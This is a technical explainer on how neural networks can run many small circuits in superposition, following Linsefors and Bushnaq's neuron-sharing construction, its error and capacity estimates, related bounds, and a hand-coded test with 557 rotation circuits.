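Linsefors and Bushnaq make four assumptions:

1. Few circuits are active at once. The number *z* is much smaller than D/d, the number of circuits that dedicated packing could hold.
2. Idle circuits are robust to noise. A small disturbance to an idle circuit's activations in one layer has no effect on its activations in the next.
3. When a circuit is idle, all its activations are zero.
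4. The weights of different circuits in the same layer are uncorrelated.

If few circuits are active, they occupy only a small part of each layer. With D = 1,000, d = 4 and S = 6, three active circuits use at most 72 neurons. Idle circuits have zero activations, so only active circuits send out signals of their own. Idle circuits can still pass on leakage, which the noise assumption is meant to prevent.

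In the construction from *Circuits in Superposition*, small errors in thousands of idle circuits added up. Under the new assumption, a small disturbance in an idle circuit disappears at the next ReLU. If a neuron in the large network serves only idle circuits, each circuit's total input to it is zero or less, even with a little leakage. The sum is therefore also zero or less, and the ReLU outputs zero. Noise can get through only at neurons that serve at least one active circuit.

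An idle circuit's neurons need negative biases to keep their activations at zero when there is noise. Without a bias, a neuron whose inputs are all zero is exactly at the ReLU's threshold, so leakage of 0.05 through a weight of 1 would make it output 0.05. A bias of −0.5 would keep the output at zero until the leakage exceeded 0.5. Making all the weights negative would also keep the output at zero, but then the neuron could never activate, because its inputs are never negative.

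Programmers often implement biases as ordinary weights from an extra neuron whose value is always 1. That doesn't work here, because the neuron would be non-zero even when its circuit was idle. Linsefors and Bushnaq mention the need for a negative bias in a footnote but leave biases out of their equations. They added biases six months later in *Rotations in Superposition*, where they also changed the embedding to handle circuits with correlated weights. If a circuit isn't robust to noise, adding two neurons can make it so. These neurons hold an on-indicator, a yes-or-no value that switches the circuit's computation on and otherwise holds it at zero.

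The construction assumes that weights are uncorrelated, so that the leaked signals partly cancel instead of adding up. Circuits that do similar things are likely to have correlated weights. Linsefors and Bushnaq believe that a more complicated construction could avoid both this assumption and the requirement that idle activations be exactly zero.

Two further assumptions went unstated in June 2025. The first is that an active circuit doesn't amplify errors relative to its signal from layer to layer. Otherwise, even a tiny error would eventually swamp the signal in a deep enough circuit. *Rotations in Superposition* states this assumption and acknowledges that the earlier construction needed it too. The second is that the set of active circuits stays the same from start to finish. In a comment, Linsefors called this assumption convenient rather than realistic, because in a real network the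 circuits used in later layers probably depend on what earlier layers compute.

### Rules for sharing neurons

Linsefors and Bushnaq divide each layer of the large network into d blocks of D/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second neuron into the second block, and so on. Two neurons of the same circuit therefore never share a neuron in the large network.

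Each circuit gets S neurons in each block, always at the same positions. Any two circuits may share at most one neuron per block, which limits how much they can interfere with each other. If circuits *t* and *u* share no neurons, *t* picks up nothing directly from *u*. If they share one, one of the S copies that *t* averages also carries *u*'s signal, so *t* picks up 1/S of that signal.

Random assignment does not guarantee this. If 557 circuits each received six random neurons from a block of 250, more than 1,000 of the roughly 155,000 pairs of circuits would share at least two neurons. Two circuits that shared all six would each pick up the other's signal at full strength.

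The embedding also contains no negative numbers. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative total, so a copy with its sign flipped would output zero when it should be active. This rules out the random sign flips that keyed storage uses to separate models.

Finally, every large neuron should serve about the same number of circuits. A neuron that serves many more than the others collects more noise, while one that serves few wastes space.

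### Choosing the sets with prime steps

The remaining task is to find many sets of S neurons in a block such that no two sets share more than one neuron. Linsefors and Bushnaq use evenly spaced sets. They choose a distance between neighbouring neurons in a set, called the step, and lay sets with that step end to end along the block. When they run out of room, they move the starting point along by one neuron and repeat. After using every starting point, they repeat the process with a different step.

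Some steps conflict with others. With S = 3, a step of 1 gives the set {1, 2, 3} and a step of 2 gives {1, 3, 5}, and these share two neurons. To avoid such conflicts, the algorithm allows only steps of the form *p* × S*ⁿ*, where *n* is zero or a positive whole number and *p* is either 1 or a number whose prime factors are all larger than S. A block of 25 neurons with S = 3 has room for six such steps:

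| Step | Distances between neurons in a set | First set | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | {1, 2, 3} | 8 |
| 3 | 3, 6 | {1, 4, 7} | 7 |
| 5 | 5, 10 | {1, 6, 11} | 5 |
| 7 | 7, 14 | {1, 8, 15} | 7 |
| 9 | 9, 18 | {1, 10, 19} | 7 |
| 11 | 11, 22 | {1, 12, 23} | 3 |

For a step of 3, the algorithm produces seven non-overlapping sets. It starts from neuron 1 and produces {1, 4, 7}, {10, 13, 16} and {19, 22, 25}, which use up every third neuron from there. It then produces {2, 5, 8} and {11, 14, 17} starting from neuron 2, and {3, 6, 9} and {12, 15, 18} starting from neuron 3.

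Sets with different steps can share at most one neuron. For example, {4, 5, 6} has a step of 1 and {2, 5, 8} has a step of 3, and they share only neuron 5. To share two neurons, both sets would need to contain a pair the same distance apart, but no distance appears twice in the table.

The same reasoning works for any S. The distance between two neurons in a set is *i* × *p* × S*ⁿ*, where *i* is between 1 and S − 1. Its prime factors larger than S determine *p*. Dividing by *p* leaves *i* × S*ⁿ*, and since *i* is smaller than S, only one combination of *i* and *n* can produce this value, so each distance belongs to a single step.

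The six steps provide 37 sets, one per circuit, whereas dedicated packing would fit only 25 circuits. Each neuron in the block serves between three and six circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq considered a variant that produces more sets but rejected it because it uses the neurons less evenly.

### How many sets can exist

A simple count limits what any method could achieve. A block of 25 neurons contains 300 pairs of neurons, and each set of three uses up three pairs. No two sets can contain the same pair, so there can be at most 100 sets. In general, a block of N neurons has room for at most

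N(N − 1) / (S(S − 1))

sets of size S. For N = 250 and S = 6, the limit is 2,075. The prime-step algorithm has 17 steps available in that case and reaches 557 sets, about a quarter of the limit. This is why the hand-coded test in *Rotations in Superposition* used 557 circuits.

Linsefors and Bushnaq noted that the count doesn't show how to reach the limit, and they asked readers for better methods. Mathematicians have studied the same question under the name "social golfer problem", which dates from 1998. In the original version, 32 golfers play once a week in groups of four, and the task is to find the most weeks they can play without any two sharing a group twice, which is ten. Here the golfers are neurons, and each group is the set of neurons assigned to one circuit.

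Published designs come much closer to the limit than prime steps do. Miller, Valkov and Abel (2025), in *Combinatorial solutions to the Social Golfer Problem*, list a known design that puts 246 players in groups of six so that every pair of players meets exactly once. It has 2,009 groups, so a block of 250 neurons could hold that many sets with four neurons left over. The groups also form 49 rounds in which every player appears exactly once. Assigning circuits to the sets round by round would therefore give each of the 246 neurons the same number of circuits at the end of every round.

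Linsefors explained in a comment on *Rotations in Superposition* that the test couldn't use more than six copies without breaking the overlap rule, though a cleverer allocation might allow more. A transversal design, a type that Miller and colleagues also use, would allow ten. The 250 neurons form ten columns of 25, and each set takes one neuron from every column by following a straight line, in a form of arithmetic with only 25 numbers. Two different lines cross at most once. With 25 slopes and 25 starting heights, there are 625 lines, more than enough for 557 circuits.

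Still, finding more sets wouldn't necessarily allow more circuits to run. At this width, 557 circuits already interfere enough to cause problems in the later layers. A shortage of sets also matters less in wider networks, because for a fixed S the limit grows with the square of the block size.

Linsefors and Bushnaq's *Challenge* (2026) uses the same kind of allocation in a one-layer network that memorises a label for each pair of input tokens. Each label gets its own set of neurons, and again the sets should overlap as little as possible and use the neurons evenly. A script written by Claude Code chose the sets, and Linsefors and Bushnaq saw no reason why the exact method should matter. However, they were only minimising the overlap, whereas the 2025 construction needs a firm limit of one shared neuron.

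### New neighbours in every layer

Two circuits are neighbours if they share a neuron. With 557 circuits in blocks of 250 and S = 6, each neuron serves about 13 circuits, so each circuit has roughly 75 neighbours. An active circuit leaks some of its signal into all of them, and some of that can return in the next layer.

If every circuit kept the same neurons in every layer, all 75 of a circuit's neighbours could send its noise back to it. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore keep the same list of sets but randomly reassign them to circuits at each layer. The weight matrix makes the move, since *Uₜˡ⁻¹* reads from a circuit's old neurons and *Eₜˡ* writes to its new ones. After the shuffle, only about ten of the 75 circuits that received the leakage are still neighbours of the active circuit. When only one circuit is active, this reduces the returning noise by a factor of almost three.

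Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed this only when they wrote the code. Their error calculation assumes that the amount of noise in an idle circuit is unrelated to whether that circuit currently shares neurons with an active one. Without reshuffling, the idle circuits with the most noise would be the ones that share neurons with active circuits.

The first layer avoids this problem because there is no earlier layer to leak. Linsefors and Bushnaq are free to choose how the circuits' inputs enter the large network, so they apply each circuit's first weights before combining anything:

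*A*⁰ = Σ *Eₜ*¹ *wₜ*¹ *aₜ*⁰, with *W*¹ set to the identity matrix.

Here *aₜ*⁰ is the input to circuit *t*, and *A*⁰ is the input to the large network. Since *W*¹ leaves its input unchanged, the first layer only applies the ReLU. Each circuit's weights have acted on its own clean input, which is zero for an idle circuit, so the only errors at this point come from active circuits that share neurons with the circuit being read. From the second layer on, the network computes on activations that already contain such errors.

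Linsefors and Bushnaq concede that this might look like cheating, but point out that a trained network can do the same. Linsefors trained small one-layer networks with noise added to their inputs, to imitate the noisier conditions of a later layer. The circuits connected sparsely to the network's neurons only when the noise was added. The hand-built construction is also sparse, with each circuit using 24 of the 1,000 neurons when d = 4 and S = 6. Linsefors expects this sparsity in almost any network that computes in superposition over several layers, because every connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. She describes the experiment as preliminary. The networks were trained to minimise squared error, which does little to discourage overlap between circuits, and two circuits sometimes ended up on exactly the same neurons.

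## How interference limits the number of circuits

The rules for sharing neurons determine how often two circuits meet, and from that one can work out how large their errors become. A circuit's error in a given layer is the difference between the average of its copies in the large network and the value it would have computed alone. Linsefors and Bushnaq divide this error into three parts:

- **Embedding overlap error** comes directly from active circuits, whose signals reach other circuits through shared neurons.
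- **Propagation error** comes from the previous layer. Any error there passes through the stored weights of all the circuits and reaches the next layer.
- **Switching error** occurs when interference turns on a neuron that should be off, or turns off one that should be on.

The calculation gives the typical size of each part up to a constant factor. For example, a network with D = 10,000 might hold 10,000 circuits with d = 10, with all the constants and signal sizes set to one. If each circuit had its own neurons, only 1,000 would fit. Each layer has ten blocks of 1,000 neurons. If every circuit neuron has S = 5 copies, each neuron in the large network serves 50 circuits.

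### Overlap with active circuits

Each of a circuit's S neurons in a block has a chance of S/(D/d) of also belonging to some other given circuit. Two circuits therefore share a neuron with probability of about S²d/D, which is 2.5% in the example. When they do, each picks up 1/S of the other's signal. The mean square of the error that one active circuit causes in another circuit is

(S²d/D) × (1/S)² = d/D.

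Extra copies don't reduce the typical (root-mean-square) error, because the number of copies, S, cancels out. With one copy, a circuit would pick up an active circuit's full signal one time in a thousand. With five copies, it picks up a fifth of the signal one time in forty. The typical error is about 0.03 in both cases, but a circuit can tolerate frequent small errors much more easily than rare large ones.

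If the signals of different active circuits are uncorrelated, their mean squares add. The typical overlap error is therefore √(*z*d/D) in an idle circuit. In an active circuit it is √((*z* − 1)d/D), because a circuit doesn't interfere with itself.

### From active circuits to idle ones and back

Overlap between circuits is the only source of error in the first layer. When one circuit is active, the roughly 250 idle circuits that share a neuron with it each pick up 0.2 of its signal, but the active circuit has no error yet.

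In the second layer, those 250 idle circuits apply their weights to the leaked signal and send the results to their new neurons. After the reshuffle, only 2.5% of them, or about six, share a neuron with the active circuit. The active circuit picks up a fifth of the signal from each of these, or 0.04. Six such terms with random signs add up to about 0.1.

The general formula follows the same route. Each of T circuits carries a mean square error of *z*d/D, and a fraction d/D of that reaches the active circuit on average, so the typical propagation error is

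√(T × *z*d/D × d/D) = √(*z*Td²/D²).

This error is √(Td/D) times as large as the overlap error in an idle circuit, or 3.2 times in the example. It depends on the total number of circuits, not only on how many are active, because the weights of idle circuits also contribute to it.

Each later layer adds another error of about the same size. An active circuit's own weights also carry its earlier errors forward. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the mean squares add up, and from layer 2 on the typical error in an active circuit is

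√((*l* − 1)*z*Td²/D²).

Errors in idle circuits stay at about √(*z*d/D) in every layer, because the ReLU removes most of what they inherit. In the example, this gives 0.03 with one active circuit and 0.07 with five. The errors in active circuits are larger and keep growing:

| Layer | Active error, *z* = 1 | Active error, *z* = 5 | Active error, *z* = 1, without suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
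| 2 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 3.2 |

From layer 2 on, these figures include only the largest term. Adding the overlap between active circuits would raise the last figure for *z* = 5 from 0.45 to 0.47.

According to an earlier post by Linsefors, *Some costs of superposition*, the number of values a network can distinguish is at most the largest signal divided by the noise. An error of 0.1 leaves about ten distinguishable values, and an error of 0.45 leaves about two. With five active circuits, a circuit that passes on continuous values would therefore convey little more than a yes or a no by layer 5.

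The switching error doesn't need a separate term. Suppose a copy receives a total of −0.3 from its own circuit, and interference adds 0.5. The copy outputs 0.2 instead of 0, so the error is 0.2. If the total from its own circuit is 0.3 and interference subtracts 0.5, the copy outputs 0 instead of 0.3, so the error is 0.3. In both cases, the error is smaller than the interference of 0.5. The other two terms already include that interference in full, because Linsefors and Bushnaq treat every neuron that an active circuit uses as if it were switched on.

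### Why idle circuits have to block noise

If noise could pass freely between idle circuits, it would grow by a factor of √(Td/D) per layer, as in the 2024 construction. Circuits need to share neurons only when Td is greater than D, which is also when this factor exceeds one. A network whose circuits must share neurons will therefore amplify noise unless something suppresses it. In the last column of the table, the noise is as large as the signal by layer 4.

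Linsefors had raised this problem in *Some costs of superposition*, where she called compounding noise "the big unknown". She expected networks to need some form of error correction but didn't know what it would be or how much of a network it would take up.

The 2025 construction relies on the flat part of the ReLU, which keeps neurons that serve only idle circuits at zero. One active circuit uses 50 of the 10,000 neurons in the example, so noise can pass through only one neuron in 200. Noise can travel between two idle circuits only if the neuron they share is one of those 50. This reduces the growth factor between idle circuits from 3.2 to about 0.2, so inherited noise dies out and almost all the noise in an idle circuit is new leakage from active ones. An active circuit can't block noise this way, because its neurons must be open to carry its signal.

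If real networks worked exactly like this, very few of their neurons would be active at once: at most 0.5% in the example with one active circuit, and 2.5% with five. In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, about 20% of MLP neurons are active. Linsefors and Bushnaq don't regard this as evidence against computation in superposition, because a network can also make a flat region out of several active neurons. For example, the function

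*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. When *x* is above 1, both neurons are on, but a small change in *x* affects them equally and cancels out. Such a pair blocks noise while both its neurons are active. It uses two neurons where one might do, but Linsefors and Bushnaq doubt that this is necessarily wasteful, because *f* may suit many circuits better than a plain ReLU.

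Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that each circuit uses only a small share of a layer's neurons. If each circuit used 20 times as many neurons, five active circuits could leave up to half of the layer open to noise. They find it hard to see how an MLP could avoid this problem. Transformers also contain layer normalization and softmax, which rescale activations and might reduce noise in some other way, but Linsefors and Bushnaq haven't investigated this. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that each function in a trained one-layer network used only a few neurons, which is some evidence for the prediction.

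### How many circuits fit on average

Suppose that the circuits have L layers and can tolerate a typical error of *ε* in the last one. The formula for active circuits then gives

T ≤ *ε*²D² / ((L − 1)*z*d²).

Capacity is proportional to D²/(*z*d²), so doubling the number of active circuits halves it. Capacity also falls with depth. A network with nine layers holds half as many circuits as one with five, because noise builds up over twice as many layers.

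With five layers and a tolerance of 0.2, the example network can hold 10,000 circuits if one is active at a time and 2,000 if five are. If ten are active, it can hold only 1,000, the same as dedicated packing, which has no interference and lets all 1,000 run at once. In general, superposition fits more circuits than dedicated packing only if

*z* < *ε*²D / ((L − 1)d).

This condition is much stricter than requiring fewer active circuits than dedicated packing could hold. In the example, *z* must be below 10, even though D/d is 1,000.

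These figures also depend on the noise never exceeding the idle circuits' tolerance. In the hand-coded test in *Rotations in Superposition*, errors grew faster than predicted once noise began to switch on idle neurons. Linsefors reports that the framework works when Td²/D² is below about 0.004. In the example, that limit would allow 4,000 circuits instead of 10,000.

### Making every circuit work on every input

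Some circuits can have large errors on some inputs even when the average error is small. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate the worst-case error separately for overlap and propagation.

Overlap causes the most noise in an idle circuit that shares a neuron with every active circuit. Such a circuit can pick up as much as *z*/S of a full signal, which is why the construction needs several copies even though they don't reduce the typical error. Suppose five circuits are active and idle circuits can tolerate noise of 0.5. With five copies per neuron, sharing with three of the active circuits is enough to exceed the tolerance if their signals add up. This happens to one or two of the 10,000 circuits on a typical input. With nine copies, which a transversal design allows at this size, an idle circuit would have to share with all five to exceed the tolerance. That happens to at least one circuit on about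 one input in thirty.

Propagation error is the sum of many small contributions, so Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that it follows a normal distribution. The largest of *n* independent draws from such a distribution is typically about √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations from the mean. Here *n* is the number of possible sets of active circuits multiplied by the *z* circuits in each set. Its logarithm grows roughly as *z* log T, so the worst-case error is about

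√(*z*²Td² log T / D²),

and the number of circuits that fit is proportional to D²/(*z*²d²), apart from the logarithm. This is the capacity formula that Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest remembering if a reader remembers only one. The second factor of *z* comes from the number of possible combinations. When more circuits can be active together, there are many more combinations, and one of them is likely to be especially bad.

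In the example, the worst error in layer 2 is about 0.43 when one circuit is active, or 4.3 times the typical error. With five active circuits, it is about 2.1, which is 9.3 times the typical error and twice the size of the signal. The second figure is only a rough estimate, because each active circuit typically receives about 30 leaks of 0.04, too few for the normal distribution to be reliable so far from its mean. The draws are also not fully independent, because the circuits occupy the same neurons for every input. Linsefors and Bushnaq expect this dependence to matter little when *z* is much smaller than T.

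The table below shows how many circuits with d = 10 would fit in a five-layer network if the error in the last layer had to stay below 0.2. "No gain" means that dedicated packing would fit at least as many circuits.

| Width D | Dedicated packing | Average error, *z* = 1 | Average error, *z* = 5 | Worst-case error, *z* = 1 | Worst-case error, *z* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | No gain | No gain |
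| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 million | 200,000 | 47,000 | No gain |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 100 million | 20 million | 3.3 million | 175,000 |

The benefit of superposition therefore depends heavily on how reliable the circuits must be. Sharing neurons helps even in the narrowest of these networks if occasional failures are acceptable, but only in very wide ones if every circuit must work on every input.

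The choice of error criterion matters even in a single layer, where no noise comes back from idle circuits. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair among *m* features with random directions when *z* of them are active. Each gate adds its readings of two features and outputs true if the sum exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 and *z* very small compared with *m*, the layer needs about 8*z* log *m* dimensions for all the outputs to be right with high probability, but 16*z* log *m* for the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero. The best choice of threshold reduces these figures to 2*z* log *m* and 4*z* log *m*. The two criteria differ because gates share readings. One unusually large reading can make every gate that uses it wrong, so errors are rare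 but occur in huge numbers. In one simulated case, none of 4,096 random trials produced a wrong output, although the expected number per trial was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. These results assume that the active features are chosen at random. If someone who knows the directions can choose the worst combination, the required number of dimensions grows as *z*² log *m*.

### Computing compared with storing

For networks without a residual stream, the estimate in *Circuits in Superposition* becomes D²/(*z*d²), divided by a logarithm. This is almost the same as the average-error formula, even though the earlier analysis missed how errors compound. The two are close because the earlier analysis had already counted the leakage from active circuits through idle circuits' weights, which happens within a single layer in its construction, and because the corrected construction prevents most of the later error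 growth. The logarithm came from the number of copies. With more copies, each large neuron serves more circuits and collects more noise, but averaging the copies cancels this effect.

The number of circuits whose values a layer can merely store is far larger. Linsefors and Bushnaq put it at roughly

(1/d) × e^(D/8*z*d),

which grows exponentially with the width. In the example, a layer could store the values of about 10⁵³ circuits if one were active at a time, compared with the 10,000 that it could run. The advantage shrinks quickly as more circuits become active. With *z* = 5, the layer could store about 7 billion and run 2,000. With *z* = 10, it could store only about 27,000 and run 1,000.

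The exact figures are unreliable. The formula comes from *Some costs of superposition*, which uses a bound on the worst overlap between two directions as an estimate of the typical overlap. A commenter pointed out that random directions typically overlap by only 1/√D, and Linsefors agreed that the assumption was probably wrong when there are many features. Another commenter applied the formula to 100 features in 100 dimensions and found that it allows only two to be active at once, although all 100 could be active without interference if their directions were at right angles.

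Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) that about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary, to store *m* features when *k* are active and a single linear map has to read all of them accurately. For a fixed *k*, the number of features still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the exponent shrinks with the square of *k*. Linsefors's formula uses *k* rather than *k*², so it probably overestimates how many features can be stored when many are active and every combination must be readable.

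### The information limit

No construction could improve much on the way that capacity grows with D and d. A footnote in *Circuits in Superposition* gives the reason in terms of description length: the shortest description of the large network can't be shorter than the shortest descriptions of all the circuits added together. If each weight holds the same number of bits in the circuits as in the large network, then Td² can't exceed D², so

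T ≤ D²/d².

In the example, this limit is one million circuits. The construction reaches 1% of the limit with one active circuit and 0.2% with five. These fractions are given by the factor *ε*²/((L − 1)*z*), the reduction needed to keep noise low.

The information limit doesn't depend on the number of active circuits, *z*, because specifying a circuit takes the same number of bits however often it runs. The limit therefore doesn't rule out a construction whose capacity falls more slowly as *z* rises. *Block structured computation in superposition* describes a way to reach a capacity of D²/d² without error when exactly one circuit is active.

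The limit also assumes that the circuits are unrelated. In the hand-coded test, each circuit has 16 weights per layer, but a single angle determines all 16. A network could in principle store many more such circuits than the number of weights suggests, although interference would still limit how many it could run.

### A proven limit for logical tasks

The description-length argument is informal, but Adler and Shavit prove a version of it for networks that compute a list of ANDs. Suppose a network with 1,000 input features must compute 10,000 of the 499,500 possible ANDs in a specified order. Identifying one such list takes about 190,000 bits, so if an architecture can compute any such list, its weights must hold at least 190,000 bits. At eight bits per weight, this requires about 24,000 weights, or a single layer with at least 154 neurons.

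Adler and Shavit's general limit is about *n*²/log *n* ANDs for a network with *n* neurons per layer and a fixed depth and precision. They describe it as the first bound to show that the number of computed features can't grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Their limit agrees with the limit of D²/d² for circuits, since an AND gate is about the smallest possible circuit.

The proof makes no assumptions about the activation function or how the neurons are connected, and it holds even if only two inputs are ever on at once. It also allows the network to give wrong answers on a fixed fraction of inputs below one half. To cover this case, Adler and Shavit choose a large set of tasks whose answers differ on so many inputs that the task can be identified from the network's answers even when some are wrong. Error-correcting codes work similarly, keeping messages different enough that the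 original can be identified from a damaged copy.

Shi and colleagues point out that errors have to be counted on the inputs that turn on exactly one pair from the list. In the example with 10,000 ANDs, a network that always output "no" without computing anything would be right on 98% of all possible pairs of inputs.

The limit also depends on whether the outputs must be in a particular order. If the network only has to produce the right set of ANDs, in any order, identifying the task takes about 71,000 bits instead of 190,000. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their strongest results may therefore overstate the limits for tasks where order doesn't matter. The results also don't apply directly to circuits that compute with continuous values.

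Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit. It computes *m* ANDs without error using about √*m* log *m* neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. For inputs that appear in few ANDs, it gives each AND its own pattern of neurons, much as the 2025 construction does for circuits. The pattern receives both inputs of its AND and responds only if both are on. The network rounds away the remaining noise after each computation, so any number of these computations can follow one another. It handles up to two active inputs. Allowing *v* active inputs increases the required width by a factor of about *v*2^*v* log *m*, which makes the construction impractical as activity rises.

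This nearly quadratic capacity is higher than the D^1.5 that Hänni and colleagues obtained for deep logical circuits. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference to the earlier scheme passing approximate values from one stage to the next, while Adler and Shavit's passes values cleaned by a threshold. Shi and colleagues argue that exactness alone can't explain the difference, because any yes-or-no answer with an error below one half becomes exact after rounding. The two results also differ in the tasks they cover, the number of active features they allow, their depth and the share of inputs on which they must succeed. D^1.5 is therefore the capacity one method achieves, not a general limit on computation in superposition.

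## A hand-coded test with 557 rotation circuits

The error formulas give the typical size of the noise up to constant factors, and they hold only while the noise is too weak to activate idle neurons. *Circuits in Superposition 2* promised a worked example to test them. Linsefors wrote one and found that the theory had left several practical details open. She set every weight by hand, without training, so any failure comes from the construction itself. She and Bushnaq published the results as *Rotations in Superposition*.

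Each circuit receives a two-dimensional unit vector and rotates it by a fixed angle in every layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq drew the angle at random for each circuit. A circuit with an angle of 40 degrees, for example, should have turned its vector by 200 degrees after five rotations. They chose rotations only for their simplicity.

### A rotation with an off switch

They began with plain rotations, then realised that these can't share neurons. A rotation preserves length, so an idle circuit that picks up a leaked vector of length 0.1 passes on a vector of length 0.1, layer after layer. The construction only works if idle circuits turn small disturbances into exactly zero.

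The solution was to make each rotation conditional on an on-indicator, *α*, which is 1 in an active circuit and 0 in an idle one. If *x*′ is the first coordinate of the rotated vector, the neuron responsible for it computes

ReLU(2*α* + *x*′ − 1).

When *α* is 1, the ReLU's input is 1 + *x*′. This is never negative, because a coordinate of a unit vector is at least −1. The ReLU therefore doesn't change it, and subtracting *α* gives *x*′. When *α* is 0, the neuron computes ReLU(*x*′ − 1), which is zero for any leaked vector shorter than 1. A second neuron does the same for the other coordinate.

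The on-indicator needs protection too, since an error in it would disturb the rotation. Each layer therefore recalculates it with two neurons:

new *α* = ReLU(2*α* − 0.5) − ReLU(2*α* − 1.5).

The result is exactly 0 when the old value is below 0.25 and exactly 1 when it is above 0.75, and it rises linearly in between. This step function removes any error smaller than 0.25. A single neuron computing ReLU(2*α* − 1) would also map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it would double any error in an active circuit. An indicator of 0.95 would become 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0, so the circuit would switch off within five layers.

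The complete circuit has four neurons:

| Neuron | Bias | Output when active | Output when idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First indicator neuron | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second indicator neuron | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First coordinate | −1 | 1 + first rotated coordinate | 0 |
| Second coordinate | −1 | 1 + second rotated coordinate | 0 |

The difference between the indicator neurons gives *α*, and subtracting *α* from each of the other two neurons gives the vector. Half of the circuit only copies a single yes or no from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq concede that this looks a little silly, but suggest thinking of it as a stand-in for more complicated logic that would decide at each layer which circuits should run.

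### Changes to the construction

The rotation circuits have biases, which the June equations left out. If each of the 13 or so circuits on a large neuron added its own bias of −0.5, the total would be almost −7, enough to silence any active circuit. The large neuron therefore includes the bias only once, which works only if all the circuits have the same biases in a given layer.

The rotation circuits meet this condition, and many others can be made to meet it. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and the next layer's weights can undo the change. Rescaling can therefore match biases of different sizes, but not of different signs. Circuits with positive and negative biases would need separate blocks of neurons, which could at most double d and would reduce the number of circuits that fit.

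A more serious problem was that the circuits' weights are correlated, contrary to the June assumption, because all the rotation circuits have the same on-indicator weights. Averaged over many random angles, the angle-dependent parts of the weights vanish, and the rest adds 2*α* to the total of every neuron. An idle circuit that picks up some on-signal therefore always passes it on as a positive contribution.

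These pushes would have ruined the test. When one circuit is active, about 13% of the idle circuits share a neuron with it and pick up a sixth of its on-signal, which their weights double to a third. In the second layer, a large neuron serving 13 circuits would then receive an average push of about 0.6, more than a bias of −0.5 can cancel.

Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore split each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits, *w̄*, and the circuit's own difference from that average, Δ*wₜ*. The large matrix becomes

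*Wˡ* = *w̄* ⊗ *Mˡ* + Σ *Eₜˡ* Δ*wₜ* *Uₜˡ⁻¹*, summed over all T circuits.

The differences are encoded as before. For the average part, each of the 16 entries of *w̄* multiplies a copy of *Mˡ*, a matrix that connects the neurons of one block to those of another (this operation is written ⊗). *Mˡ* is 1/S wherever some circuit needs a connection and slightly negative everywhere else, just enough to make the interference between different circuits average zero.

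Rotations satisfy the rule that active circuits must not amplify errors, because they preserve the lengths of both the vector and its error. According to Linsefors and Bushnaq, other circuits could amplify errors in individual layers if they removed enough noise every few layers to satisfy the rule on average.

### The design and its predicted errors

The large network has D = 1,000 neurons per layer, divided into four blocks of 250, and S = 6. It holds T = 557 circuits, one for each set of neurons that the prime-step method provides. Together, the circuits have 2,228 neurons per layer, more than twice as many as the large network. The network has six layers including the input, and the signal passes through five rotations.

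With one active circuit, Linsefors and Bushnaq ran the network 557 times, once for each circuit. With two or three, they ran it 55,700 times on random combinations. There are 28.6 million possible trios, so the test covered about one in 500 of them. The largest errors still fluctuated a little as the sample grew, and some untested combinations probably produce larger errors.

For one active circuit, the predicted mean squared error in the rotated vector grows in every layer after the first by

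T(d/D − 1/(ST))² = 557 × (0.004 − 0.0003)² ≈ 0.0076.

The simpler formula, Td²/D², gives 0.0089. Linsefors and Bushnaq kept the correction 1/(ST) because it noticeably improved the fit at this size. After five rotations, the predicted mean squared error is 4 × 0.0076, or about 0.03, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.17.

A second active circuit makes a much bigger difference than the simple formula suggests, and the on-indicator is mostly to blame. When two active circuits share a coordinate neuron, each adds 2*α* to it as well as a rotated coordinate. Over both coordinates, the constant contributes 2² + 2² = 8 to the mean square, while the vector contributes only 1. With *z* active circuits, the prediction for rotation *l* is

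(*l* − 1)(9*z* − 8) × T(d/D − 1/(ST))² + 9*l*(*z* − 1) × (d/D − 1/(ST)).

| Rotation | Predicted mean squared error, *z* = 1 | *z* = 2 | *z* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Linsefors and Bushnaq guessed, rather than derived, that the average weights contribute according to the same formula as the differences. They checked the guess numerically, and it fitted well when the errors and S were small but was off by up to 50% when they were larger.

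### How many rotations worked

Linsefors and Bushnaq compared the circuits with a baseline that always outputs the zero vector. The correct vector has length 1, so the baseline's error is always exactly 1. The table below shows how many of the five rotations the network completed before its errors reached 1.

| Active circuits | Average error below baseline | Every tested error below baseline |
|---|---|---|
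| 1 | First 4 rotations | First 2 rotations |
| 2 | First 3 rotations | First rotation only |
| 3 | First 3 rotations | None |

The formula predicted that the average circuit would beat the baseline on all five rotations in every case. With one active circuit, it predicted a mean squared error of 0.03 on the fifth rotation, but the measured error had reached the baseline of 1. The formula was accurate for the first rotation with one active circuit, then underestimated the measurements by more and more as the errors grew. It predicts a steady rise from layer to layer, but the measured errors accelerated, most visibly from the third rotation on.

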